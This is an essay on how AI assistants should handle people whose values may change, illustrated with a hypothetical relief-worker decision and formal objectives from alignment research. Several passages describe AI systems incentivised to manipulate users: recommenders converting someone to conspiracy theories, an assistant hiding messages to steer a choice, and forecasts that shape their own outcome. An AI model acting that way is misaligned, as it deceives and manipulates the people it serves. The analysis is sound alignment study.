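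The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example about childbirth from the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose 50% of people who give birth say it was miraculous. A pregnant woman might conclude that she has a 50% chance of finding it miraculous. But suppose only 10% of those who decline an epidural, an injection that numbs the pain, say so. If she is going to decline one, the 50% figure doesn't apply to her. Moss argues that even if she merely can't rule out declining, she doesn't know that her chance is 50%.

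The problem could easily mislead Lena's assistant. For example, the records might cover 1,000 returned relief workers, of whom 900 had been keen to go and 100 reluctant. If 810 of the keen workers and 30 of the reluctant ones are glad they went, 84% of all returned workers are glad, but only 30% of those who were reluctant, like Lena. The records may also omit workers who quit early.

Using a narrower group doesn't fully solve this. The assistant could look for reluctant workers of Lena's age with her profession and family ties, but it might find only four, and then one person's answer would move the estimate by 25 percentage points. It also can't be sure which similarities matter, because whether someone comes to love relief work might depend on a trait that nobody recorded or one that shows only during the posting.

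Moss's standard for knowledge may be stricter than a decision requires. If the woman thinks she is equally likely to accept or decline the epidural, she can average the figures for the two groups and act on the result. But she can do this only if she knows that the epidural matters. Someone deciding about a transformative experience often doesn't know which differences between people matter.

### Forecasts by machines

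An AI system might do better than Lena by combining detailed information about her with data on many other people. Researchers have built "digital twins", language models instructed to answer as a particular person would. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The twins predicted participants' answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Twins given only demographic details scored about 71% on the same measure.

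The 85% is the twin's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency, so the twin's raw accuracy is lower. If someone gives the same answer twice 80% of the time, her twin would get 68% of her answers right. Later results were less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng et al., 2025) compared twins with the people they simulated across 19 new studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between their answers. Detailed personal data helped the twins predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a specific person's exact answers.

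Doctors face a more practical version of this task when a patient can't communicate, and they usually ask a relative what the patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed tests of this practice and found that relatives and other surrogates were right 68% of the time. A machine would not have to be very accurate to match that. Smucker, Houts and colleagues (2000) found that guessing the most common choice among elderly patients did about as well as asking the surrogates the patients had chosen.

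Results like these led bioethicists to propose patient preference predictors, statistical tools that estimate a patient's wishes from those of similar people. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on the patient's own writing and past decisions, but did not test its accuracy.

None of these studies tested predictions of people's preferences after a life-changing event. The digital twins predicted answers from people whose lives had gone on much as before. The studies of surrogates mostly used hypothetical illnesses, so a correct prediction matched what the patient said while imagining the illness, not what she would say after living with it. A personalised predictor trained on everything Lena has written might model the top row of her table very well but give almost no information about the middle row.

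### Telling change from noise

Even a forecast of Lena's present preferences can only be so accurate, because people don't always give the same answer twice. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured this by asking 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons over up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session.

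On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated cases between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They changed more often when there were several points in favour of each patient. A predictor that always gave a participant's usual answer would be wrong about as often as the participant changed answers.

Some of this was inconsistency, but some participants also seemed to change how they decided. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the models matched slightly less closely as the time between sessions grew. Many participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have been working out what mattered to them, or they may just have been tired, in which case an AI should prefer their earlier answers. The choices look the same either way, so the researchers recommend also collecting people's reasons.

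The instability made prediction harder. Models trained on one person's choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. For the least stable group, errors also generally increased as the test questions got further from the training data. The choices were about hypothetical patients and were made within days of each other, with no important event in between.

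Lena's assistant could use the repeated questions as a partial check. If she reversed 10% of her answers within an afternoon and 40% after six months in the posting, ordinary inconsistency probably wouldn't explain the whole difference. Her reasons would also help, since "I had never seen what one nurse can do" suggests a different kind of change from "I hadn't slept". But the assistant could run this check only after she had taken the posting.

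### Forecasts that change the result

If the assistant tells Lena what it expects, the forecast may affect what happens. She might stay through the bad weeks and put more effort into friendships there if she is told she will come to love the work, or stay ready to leave if she is told she will hate it. Wright and colleagues suggest that people's beliefs about how stable others are can have a similar effect, by leading them to create situations in which others behave as expected. Robins and colleagues (2005) followed 295 college students for four years and found that students' beliefs about whether their traits could change predicted how much those traits did change. That is only a correlation, and students who were already changing may have been quicker to believe in change.

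When a forecast affects its own result, more than one forecast can be accurate. Suppose that if the assistant tells Lena her chance of coming to value the work is above half, she commits herself to it and the chance is 95%. Otherwise, the chance is 40%. Forecasts of 95% and 40% would both be correct, so the assistant can't use accuracy to choose between them.

Training the assistant to be accurate could make matters worse. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is about 0.05 for the 95% forecast and 0.24 for the 40% one. The assistant would score better by telling Lena that she will love the work, whether or not loving it would be good for her. An objective that rewards only accurate prediction can therefore create an influence incentive.

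A secret forecast still has influence if the assistant acts on it. If the assistant predicts that Lena would never come to value relief work, and so doesn't tell her that the organisation has extended its deadline, she will stay. As with the hidden dinner invitation, nothing that happens later will show the assistant that its prediction was wrong.

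## Building one standard from earlier and later selves

The initial-reward and final-reward objectives each use the ratings of only one of Lena's selves. Her assistant could instead build a single standard from all of her selves. It could take a weighted sum of what each self wants, or ask what she would want if she fully understood both lives.

### A weighted sum

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, compares a person whose values change to a group whose members disagree. When Lena decides about the posting, she decides on behalf of everyone she has been and will be. Pettigrew's rule gives an option $a$ the value

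$$V(a) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid a) \sum_{i} \alpha_{s,i}\, U_{s,i}(s).$$

Here $s$ is a complete possible history, including what she values at each time in it. $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability, given her present beliefs, that this history comes about if she chooses $a$. $U_{s,i}(s)$ is how highly her self at time $i$ in $s$ rates $s$, and $\alpha_{s,i}$ is the weight that self receives. The weights within a history add up to 1. If her values never change, every self gives the same rating and the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

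Suppose that each of Lena's paths is certain and contains just two selves, the present one with weight $1-w$ and a later one with weight $w$. Then, per year of the life that follows,

$$V(\text{going}) = 2(1-w) + 8w = 2 + 6w,$$

$$V(\text{staying}) = 6(1-w) + 7w = 6 + w.$$

Going scores higher than staying only when $w$ is above 0.8, which gives the later Lena more than four times the weight of the present one. With equal weights, staying scores 6.5 and going scores 5. The sum leaves out the returned Lena's view of the life she turned down, because each self rates only the history she belongs to.

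Pettigrew defends averaging on the grounds that a compromise should be no further from people's views than it has to be. In one of his examples, three friends rate the cinema at 3, 8 and 6 and darts at 6, 9 and 3. Group ratings of 6 for the cinema and 1 for darts would be a poor compromise, since 6 and 4 are closer to each friend's ratings.

*Choosing for changing selves I*, a blog post on the theory, compares Lena's obligation to consider her future selves to a moral duty to others. Her decision will affect them, so she has to take their values into account, though she may give her present values somewhat more weight. She may also owe something to past selves whose sacrifices put her where she is.

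These duties leave her a lot of room. In his article on nudging, Pettigrew says that every self should get some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent, and that a self may be owed more if the decision affects it disproportionately. Lena may, but need not, give less weight to a future self she barely recognises. She could defend a $w$ of 0.3 because the returned relief worker seems like a stranger, or 0.9 because that stranger will live with the result for decades. Under the theory, she should stay with one of these weights and go with the other.

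That freedom is less of a problem for Lena than for her assistant. She can choose a weight as part of making up her mind, but if the assistant picks 0.85 over 0.75, it has made the decision for her. Pettigrew suggests estimating people's weights from what they say and how they have chosen before, but he accepts that many people have never set any. Even how much someone puts into her pension depends on how much she cares about her retired self, and few people have worked that out.

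The ranking can also change with how finely someone describes the outcomes, so Pettigrew requires a description detailed enough to include everything that any past, present or possible future self cares about. Lena's assistant would therefore have to know what the returned Lena will care about before it could list the outcomes properly. Making the weights add up to 1 is questionable too when one history contains fewer selves than another. If the posting might kill Lena, averaging over the years she lives would not, by itself, count the lost years as a loss. Pettigrew compares this to a familiar objection to average utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise average welfare.

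### Comparing the strength of preferences

The threshold of 0.8 assumes that all the Lenas use the same scale. Doubling the ratings of the Lena who went would turn her 8 into 16 and her 3 into 6. She would still make the same choices, including choices between gambles. But going would then score $2 + 14w$, and it would beat staying whenever $w$ is above about 0.31. With equal weights, the assistant would switch from helping her stay to helping her go, although nothing about Lena has changed.

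The usual way of measuring utility leaves this open. We give someone's worst outcome one number and her best outcome a higher one. To measure any other outcome, we find the gamble between those two that she thinks is equally good. If she is indifferent between the outcome and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst, it goes 70% of the way up the scale. This locates every outcome between the two ends, but we chose the numbers at the ends ourselves.

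A learned reward model has a related problem. In the Bradley-Terry model, the unit of reward depends on how consistently people choose. If the posting made Lena choose more consistently, the model could double the gap between her ratings even if she cared no more about the difference than before.

Pettigrew thinks there is a fact about how strong an earlier self's desires are compared with a later self's. He holds that the strength of a desire is a real feature of a person's mind, which affects how much she will risk for something and how disappointed she is if she doesn't get it. He considers several ways of measuring both selves' desires on one scale and rejects most of them.

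The economist John Harsanyi proposed that someone could imagine being each of two people in turn and ask which she would rather be. Using this method, Lena would have to imagine being the woman who comes back, and Paul says she can't do that.

Another approach scores each person's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Pettigrew objects that a man could then make lemon ice cream more valuable to himself just by imagining worse outcomes. Applied only to Lena's two options, the rule would also discard most of the information in her table, because the path each self prefers would score 1 and the other 0. Going would score $w$ overall and staying would score 1, so going could never score higher than staying, however much the returned Lena loved her life.

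A more promising idea is to look for things Lena values equally before and after. Pettigrew discusses Aneri, who is deciding whether to join the police and expects that the job would make her value conformity more. Although she will surely like chocolate ice cream as much as ever, and vanilla a bit less, a complete outcome includes her career as well as her dessert. Once she is a police officer, she rates every life in the police more highly and every life outside it less highly, whatever she is eating. At most, the difference that chocolate makes to her ratings stays the same.

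A constant difference fixes the unit of the scale but not its zero. In many problems the zero doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every option doesn't change the ranking. It matters here because the Lena who goes exists only if she goes. Adding 1 to both of that Lena's ratings raises the score for going but not the score for staying, so the threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.67.

Pettigrew's own answer, the "matching intervals" solution, uses comparisons between differences. After coming home from the posting, Lena might judge that life after going has risen in her estimation by exactly the gap she used to see between that life and her dream job at home. If she used to rate the dream job at 8 and life after going at 2, the gap was 6, so she now rates life after going at 8. She might also judge that staying has fallen by the gap she used to see between her old life, which she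 rated at 6, and a duller one, which she rated at 3. Her rating for staying is then 3. Two judgements like these fix both the unit and the zero.

This is easier than measuring the absolute strength of a desire, and people say things like "I care about this now as much as I used to care about my career". But she has to remember accurately how strongly she felt before an experience that changed how she feels. She also can't make these judgements until she is back, so before the posting her assistant would have to predict them. A modest error could matter a great deal, since doubling the scale moved the threshold from 0.8 to 0.31.

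Pettigrew credits R. A. Briggs with first raising the problem of comparing a person's own selves. In a 2015 article, Briggs surveyed possible solutions and pointed out that comparing two stages of one life differs in some ways from comparing two people, so a method that works for one may fail for the other. An assistant could also refuse to compare the selves and act only on conclusions that hold on every scale, but in Lena's case there are none unless one of her selves gets no weight.

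### Deciding for oneself as if for someone else

Paul objects that relying on other people's reports is inauthentic. Her objection applies to this theory too, since Lena would have to estimate her later self's ratings from such reports. Pettigrew quotes Paul's warning that we would then face "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality" instead of by our own deliberation. In effect, Lena would be treating her future self as a third party whose interests she looks up and adds to a sum.

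Pettigrew replies, much as Dougherty and colleagues do, that Lena would be using the reports as evidence of what she herself will value rather than obeying them. This seems right about the evidence, but Paul's worry also applies to the weights given to earlier and later selves. Even if Lena knew for certain that the returned Lena would give her life an 8, she could still ask why a woman with different values should have a say in what she does now. Pettigrew answers that the person choosing is more than her present self. People who plan for their old age seem to accept something like that, though most expect to want roughly the same things then.

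The worry is greater when an assistant does the calculation. In Pettigrew's theory, the present Lena chooses, though she has to consider her earlier and later selves. If her assistant chose the weights, estimated the ratings and arranged the posting, none of her selves, including the present one, would make the decision.

Pettigrew has applied the theory to something similar, the test for nudges. Sunstein (2024) himself asks whether the judgements people make before a nudge should count, and an obvious repair is to require approval both before and after. Pettigrew uses two versions of a choice about adopting a child to argue that this isn't enough.

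| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

In both versions, someone who doesn't adopt keeps the ratings he had before. The Unhappy Parent prefers parenthood before and after adopting, so a nudge towards adoption would pass the repaired test. But it would take him from a life he rates at 120 to one he rates at 12, and Pettigrew thinks nudging him would be wrong.

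He therefore distinguishes local utilities, which are a self's own ratings, from global utilities, which are the weighted sums a person should use to decide. On his amended test, a nudge is legitimate if the person's global utilities favour it both before and after. Suppose the present self gets three times the weight of the later one. For the Unhappy Parent, adopting scores $\frac{3}{4}(128) + \frac{1}{4}(12) = 99$ against 120 for not adopting, so the nudge fails. For the Happy Parent, adopting scores $\frac{3}{4}(8) + \frac{1}{4}(128) = 38$ against 12, so the nudge passes.

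The amended test gives an uncomfortable result for the Happy Parent. He wants to remain child-free, and Pettigrew introduces the case as one where nudging him seems illegitimate, but the test approves the nudge because his later self's rating is so large. At 128, any weight above one-thirtieth on that rating would be enough to override his present preference. Unless we are very confident that 128 and 12 are on the same scale, the high rating looks like a weak reason for a government to steer someone into parenthood.

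With the same weights, going scores 3.5 for Lena and staying scores 6.25, so under the test her assistant could not nudge her into the posting. Multiplying the returned Lena's ratings by two and a half would reverse the result.

### Letting each year's self judge that year

One way to avoid arguing about weights is to let each self judge the time she lives through. This is the real-time objective, which Carroll and colleagues write as

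$$U_{\text{RT}} = R_{\theta_0}(x_0) + R_{\theta_1}(x_1) + \dots + R_{\theta_{H-1}}(x_{H-1}).$$

The subscript on $R$ now changes at every step, so the rating for each moment comes from the person's cognitive state at that moment. Recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning optimize something close to this objective, because they usually treat a click or another sign of engagement as the reward, and users click on what they want at the time.

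Suppose the present Lena judges the first year of either life, and her values have changed by the second. Over $H$ years, going is worth $2 + 8(H-1)$ and staying is worth $6 + 7(H-1)$.

| Years counted | Going | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 34 | 34 |
| 6 | 42 | 41 |
| 10 | 74 | 69 |

The two paths tie at five years, and going wins from six years on. This is the weighted sum again, with each self weighted by how long she lasts. At five years, the later Lena is the judge for four-fifths of the time, which is the 0.8 threshold. Someone still has to choose the weight indirectly, by choosing the number of years.

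Including the hardship of the posting would only delay the result. If the hardship took 10 points off Lena's score, going would score higher from the sixteenth year instead of the sixth. A gain of one point a year eventually outweighs any fixed loss.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers a simplified setting in which a person has two possible cognitive states. She starts in the first, a particular action by the AI moves her permanently to the second, and nothing happens by chance. If she could have a higher average reward per step after the change than the best she could have without it, then over a long enough horizon, every policy that is best for the real-time objective will change her.

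Getting her to the second state takes a limited number of steps and loses a limited number of points, say $L$. If the AI then gains $g$ points at every step, the total gain exceeds the loss once more than $L/g$ steps remain. For Lena, $L$ is the 4 points lost in the first year and $g$ is 1, so going scores higher when more than four years follow. Her case differs slightly from the theorem's because staying also changes her, but the arithmetic is the same.

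The theorem depends only on whether she will give higher ratings afterwards, regardless of whether that is because her life has improved or because she has become easier to please. This is why the real-time objective favours converting Bob to conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues also note that the objective can go wrong even when all of a person's selves agree about what is best. Suppose the posting would make Lena so cheerful that she rated life after going at 9 and the life she would have had by staying at 10. Every possible Lena would prefer staying. But she would rate each later year at 9 if she went and only 7 if she stayed, so with a horizon of four years or more, the assistant would send her.

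The Unhappy Parent's case has the same structure in reverse. He prefers parenthood at every stage, but the sum recommends against it because parenthood lowers all his ratings. People who agree with Pettigrew about this case seem to think that how highly someone rates her life matters, as well as which life she prefers. They then need a reason not to send the cheerful Lena. They might say that her later ratings reflect her mood rather than how good her life is, but the ratings alone don't show that.

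If long horizons reward influence, a designer might shorten them. An assistant that looked only one year ahead would help Lena stay. Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of horizon length that help explain why earlier researchers disagreed about shortening it.

A short horizon rules out some kinds of influence, since an AI can't learn a ten-step plan for changing someone if it is trained to optimize over fewer than ten steps. It can also remove the incentive to influence someone by ending before the gains arrive, as it does for Lena. But a short horizon also leaves out delayed harms. Clickbait raises engagement now and damages the reader's trust later, so a system that optimizes only for the next click will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

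So no horizon is safe in general. A short one also leads an assistant to give bad advice. If Lena needed an operation followed by a miserable year of recovery, an assistant with a one-year horizon would advise against it, even though her values wouldn't change.

### What she would want if she knew enough

The weighted sum uses each self's ratings as they are, even if they rest on mistakes. Philosophers have long suggested that what is good for someone depends on what she would want if she were better informed. Henry Sidgwick discussed a version of this idea in the nineteenth century, in which a person accurately foresees and vividly imagines the consequences of every course open to her.

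The best-known modern version comes from Peter Railton. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so clear fluids are what is good for him. Theories of this kind are called ideal advisor theories, because they base a person's good on what an improved version of her would advise her to want in her actual situation. The advisor's wishes for herself don't matter. A fully informed Lena would have no use for a briefing about the posting, but she might well want the real Lena to have one.

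Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, proposed something similar for advanced AI in 2004. In his example, someone wants a diamond that is in box B but thinks it is in box A. She will ask for box A, but in a clear sense she wants box B. His proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, extends this idea to humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed.

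Yudkowsky identified three problems that extrapolation could run into. "Spread" is uncertainty about where it would lead, "muddle" is conflict within the result, and "distance" is how hard the result would be for the actual person to understand and accept. Lena's case could involve a lot of all three. Her assistant can't reliably predict how she would change, the two lives pull her in different directions, and the reasons she would have after returning might mean little to her now.

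In the formal model, idealisation corresponds to what Carroll and colleagues call the privileged-reward objective,

$$U_{\text{priv}} = R_{\theta^*}(x_0) + R_{\theta^*}(x_1) + \dots + R_{\theta^*}(x_{H-1}),$$

where $\theta^*$ is whichever cognitive state the designer considers the right one to judge from. They give coherent extrapolated volition as an example, along with methods that correct for people's cognitive biases.

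They have no objection to this if the designer has found the right standard, but the formula doesn't help anyone find it. If $\theta^*$ is the present Lena, staying scores higher, as it does under the initial-reward objective. If it is the Lena who went, going scores 80 over ten years and staying scores 30. An ideal advisor theory is meant to supply a better candidate than either, but Lena may never be able to reach the advisor's cognitive state, and Carroll and colleagues restrict their model to reachable states.

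Even with the right standard, Lena could end up unhappy, because the objective scores her life by the advisor's values, not by how she comes to feel about it. Suppose the advisor thinks relief work is the best life for her, but the real Lena would come to hate it after a decade. The assistant would keep encouraging her to do it, just as the assistant in the writer's curse keeps encouraging Derek.

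### Whether one person could know both lives

In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued that the ideal advisor may not be a possible person. She has to compare the lives someone could lead, which requires knowing what each is like from the inside. Reading about them isn't enough, for the reasons Paul later gave about transformative experiences. So she presumably has to live each one, or do something equivalent.

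Sobel considered two ways she might do this. She could live the lives one after another, remembering each as she begins the next, but then she wouldn't experience the later lives as they really are. His example is an Amish person, whose experience of life depends partly on not knowing what other ways of life society offers. Someone who remembers living several of them can't have that experience. Similarly, some of Lena's contentment at home might depend on never having seen a relief camp.

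The order in which the advisor experienced the two lives would matter too. If she did the relief work first, she might then find Lena's flat and office stifling, or be very glad of them. If she lived at home first, she might find the camp thrilling, or miss her friends throughout. Different orders could produce different advice, and the idea of full information doesn't determine which order is correct.

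Alternatively, the advisor could forget each life before starting the next, then recover all the memories at the end. She would experience each life without interference from the others. But her response to the combined memories would still depend on whatever character she had by then. The relief worker's memories might seem noble to one person and grim to another.

Rosati emphasised that what a person notices and appreciates about a life depends on her temperament, abilities and concerns. Only people with certain traits can fully appreciate some lives, and those traits would prevent them from appreciating other lives. An advisor who could appreciate all these lives might have so little in common with Lena that Lena would have no particular reason to listen to her.

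Sobel also worried that the advisor would be too superior. The advisor might see an ordinary human life much as we see severe brain damage, and conclude that the person she was advising would be better off dead.

### Replies to Sobel and Rosati

Railton's version already partly protects against this last problem. The advisor has to say what she would want if she were going to be in Lena's position, with Lena's limitations, rather than whether she would enjoy giving up her own superior knowledge. This helps if she can set aside her attachment to what she knows, but Sobel doubted that she could.

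Defenders can also require less of the ideal advisor. Lena's advisor only needs to compare two lives, not every life Lena could lead, and may not need to know either perfectly. Sobel himself later defended a limited use of idealisation, arguing that a person's preference should respond to what an option is really like, not to a false picture of it. An assistant could correct Lena's belief that relief workers never see their families, and it would not need to construct an all-knowing advisor first.

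How much the advisor can know about a life without living it also depends on how far imagination can go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Amy Kind's view that someone with a good enough imagination could work up gradually from babysitting to imagining parenthood. Nomy Arpaly suggests that we often fail to foresee an experience because some details haven't occurred to us. For example, few people have considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach. If they are right, an advisor could understand a lot about both lives while keeping a single character. The encyclopedia adds that this appeal to imagination is least convincing for extreme changes, such as gaining or losing a sense.

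In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson suggested using many advisors to work out a single person's coherent extrapolated volition. Each advisor would start from a different point in the person's life or develop along a different path, and together they would vote and bargain as a sort of parliament. No one advisor would have to hold every life in mind, and no particular order of lives would be favored.

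This is a good answer to the problem of order, but it loses the single authoritative verdict that made an ideal advisor attractive. If 60 of Lena's 100 advisors favour going and 40 favour staying, someone has to decide whether the majority wins or strong feelings count for more. The weighted sum raised the same questions about weights and scales. The parliament would be most useful when nearly all its members agreed.

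An assistant could also follow Yudkowsky's idea of acting only where there is agreement, and treat serious disagreement as a sign that the facts don't settle the matter. It would then leave the choice to Lena, which seems reasonable. But it would be relying on her authority to decide, since the advisors hadn't told it what was good for her.

### What information cannot settle

Even if the advisor were possible, full information would solve only part of Lena's problem. Suppose the assistant could correct every mistake in her picture of the posting without changing her values, and she then rated life after going at 7 instead of 2. She would prefer going to staying, which she rates at 6, and the assistant could rightly help her go. Her earlier reluctance would have rested on a mistake, like the traveller's craving for milk.

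But suppose the facts raised her rating only to 4. She would still prefer staying. The rise from 4 to the returned Lena's 8 would come from a change in what she cares about, and no further fact could produce it. A fully informed advisor with Lena's present values would tell her to stay, while an equally informed advisor with the returned Lena's values would tell her to go, and neither could point to a mistake in the other's advice.

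Some philosophers deny that this could happen. Michael Smith argued that fully rational people with all the relevant information would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation. If so, at least one of the two advisors must be less than fully rational. But ordinary information and consistency don't seem enough to guarantee convergence, and a more demanding idea of rationality would have to favour one set of values over the other. Pettigrew rejects the view that there is one correct set of utilities for everyone because he finds it implausibly strong.

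Yudkowsky's formula asks what people would want if they knew more and were also more like the people they wished they were. The second condition can justify some changes of values. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and has no time for frivolity but wishes he cared about it a little more. His friend Gail seems to him to strike the right balance, and he feels sure that spending more time with her would change him in that way. An assistant that encouraged the friendship would help him become someone he already wants to be.

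Carroll and colleagues say their formal model can't directly represent a wish like Giang's, because its reward functions rate events, not changes from one reward function to another. They think a model that could represent such wishes might better capture whether influence on a person is legitimate. Under that model, an assistant would encourage Giang. But Lena has never wished to care more about relief work. If anything, she would prefer not to become someone who could leave her friends behind, and learning more about the posting might only make her surer of that.

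## Judging how the change comes about instead of which preferences win

Most people want the AI to leave Bob alone instead of converting him to conspiracy theories, and many would let it nudge Diana off her couch, although the two cases are mathematically identical. Carroll and colleagues argue that if those judgements are right, no single objective based only on the formal model can treat both people correctly.

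A designer could reply that the model should include whatever makes the cases different. Carroll and colleagues prove that she can turn any way of scoring complete histories into an ordinary MDP by storing everything that has happened so far in the state and giving the whole reward at the end. She could therefore deduct points from every history in which the AI deceived someone. But she would first have to decide which actions count as deception, and she can't learn that from people's ratings, since the converted Bob rates his own conversion at 100.

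### Rules that limit influence

A designer who can't tell good influence from bad could try to limit all of it. This requires a baseline, and Carroll and colleagues use the inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing. They say an AI influences someone if the probabilities of that person's future cognitive states differ from what they would have been under that policy.

Their natural-shifts objective judges each year by the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the AI:

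$$U_{\text{nat}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(x_t),$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy. Let $p$ be the chance that Lena would take the posting if her assistant did nothing. If the present Lena judges the first of ten years, staying scores $69 - 36p$ and going scores $20 + 54p$. The assistant helps her go if $p$ is above about 0.54 and helps her stay if it is lower. So it takes whichever way she was already leaning and pushes her further, which is an odd result for a rule meant to restrain it.

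The objective avoids lock-in when people would have changed by themselves, but it doesn't help anyone do better than they would have alone. It also doesn't reliably prevent influence. Derek would have kept his ambition to be a poet if the assistant had left him alone, so that ambition is the standard under the objective, and the assistant still leads him into a life he hates.

A stricter version forbids influence altogether. The constrained objective maximises real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the probabilities of the person's future cognitive states as they would have been without the assistant. If Lena's chance of going would be 30% without the assistant, it must still be 30% with it. Since a cognitive state can include beliefs, the rule might even prevent the assistant from telling her something she wouldn't otherwise have learned. Carroll and colleagues find that in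 most of their examples the rule permits only inaction.

Even this rule doesn't guarantee decent behaviour. Suppose we count only changes in values. Lena had a 30% chance of going, and the assistant accidentally raised it to 40% by mentioning free flights home. It could then comply with the rule by frightening her until the chance fell back to 30%. The rule applies to where she is likely to end up, so manipulation in one direction can cancel manipulation in the other.

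The myopic objective scores only the next step, using the person's preferences at the time. An AI with this objective would help Lena stay, keep showing conspiracy theories to a converted Bob, and encourage Derek to write, because each of them wants that now.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows influence when every possible self would welcome the result. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if each reachable cognitive state rates it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, their ParetoUD objective picks one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy would be better for one self without being worse for another. These are the totals for Lena over ten years:

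| Who is judging | Staying | Going |
|---|---|---|
| Lena now | 60 | 20 |
| Lena after going | 30 | 80 |
| Lena after staying | 70 | 20 |

In every case, the rule requires the assistant to leave Lena's chance of going as it would be without the assistant. If she will stay unless the assistant acts, the rule forbids helping her go, because two of the three Lenas would be worse off. If she will go unless the assistant acts, the rule forbids helping her stay, because the Lena who goes would lose 50 points. If she has a 30% chance of going, the assistant must not change that chance, because raising it makes things worse for the present Lena and lowering it makes things worse for the Lena who goes.

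This objective has one advantage over the weighted sum. It compares numbers only within a row, so it doesn't matter whether one Lena's 8 means the same as another's. Kanwal and Tran object that because inaction always passes the test, the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. An assistant that followed it could still help Lena in many ways, such as by fixing her boiler, but not with the choice she most wants help with.

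Requiring unanimity also protects people less than it seems to. In Carroll and colleagues' table of optimal policies, the man who can drink enough water only if the assistant makes him anxious about dehydration is an example. Making him anxious is optimal under ParetoUD because his calm self and his anxious selves all rate drinking two units above drinking one, even though his rating of his own situation falls from −1 to −5. The selves rate only what happens in the world, so none of them can object to being turned into another.

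These rules, apart from the myopic one, also depend on what counts as doing nothing. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing real news as inaction because a feed ranked by users' votes would probably show it, and they admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Because Lena's assistant handles her messages, "doing nothing" when the relief organisation writes to her could mean delivering the letter or leaving it unopened. The two would lead to different lives, so whoever defines the default largely decides which one she has.

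### Legitimate value change

Nora Ammann's *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* drops the baseline and asks what makes a change of values acceptable. Her question is about procedure. A change can be legitimate or illegitimate whatever the new values are, just as an election can be fair or rigged whoever wins. This approach is attractive for Lena's assistant because it could judge how the change comes about without first deciding whether the returned Lena's values are better.

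Ammann compares people who come to love jazz in different ways. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, which gives him what Callard calls a proleptic reason to keep listening. He goes to more concerts, struggles at first, and gradually learns to hear what a friend hears in the music. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Daniel's change seems fine and Elsa's doesn't, although both end up loving jazz.

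Ammann suggests that the two cases differ in how much each person determined the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have given up at any point. Elsa may have chosen to attend the first meetings, but the cult's methods then undermined her ability to leave.

A third listener, Finley, is harder to classify. A recommendation system keeps showing Finley videos about jazz, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley wasn't trying to appreciate jazz either, and the company running the system wanted its users to keep watching. Ammann thinks the case has features of both legitimate and illegitimate change. She allows that legitimacy may come in degrees and presents self-determination as a starting point for a fuller account.

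On this view, an AI can go wrong by causing illegitimate change, for instance when a system built to predict what people want ends up shaping what they want. It can also go wrong by obstructing legitimate change. The workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* makes the same argument and treats both as problems for alignment.

Besides the hidden dinner invitation, her account of obstruction covers value collapse, an idea she borrows from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. When people write down what they value as a metric, they start to notice what the metric measures and overlook the rest. A student who watches her grade average may stop noticing whether she is curious, and so lose the chance to find out that the metric left something out.

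An AI that optimises for a written-down value can make this worse. Ammann's example is a firm that uses an AI system to process job applications. The system optimises for the criteria the firm has already written down, so it misses anything interesting about an applicant that falls outside them. A human evaluator reading the applications might have learned something new about what the firm wants. Lena's assistant could do the same by suggesting only friends, books and holidays that fit its current model of her. She would come across fewer things that might change her mind, even if the assistant hid nothing in particular.

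Ammann argues that this kind of obstruction wrongs people because it takes away their freedom to shape their own lives. She draws partly on John Stuart Mill, who reasoned that since people have so often been wrong about what is good, they should protect their ability to discover it again.

### Objections to the account

Readers who discussed Ammann's posts raised several difficulties. One pointed out that people take on new values whenever they join a new social group, at first as a sort of mask, and that this is usually harmless. Hardly anyone plans this change or stays ready to stop it. If self-determination has to be deliberate, many ordinary changes in people's values don't count as self-determined.

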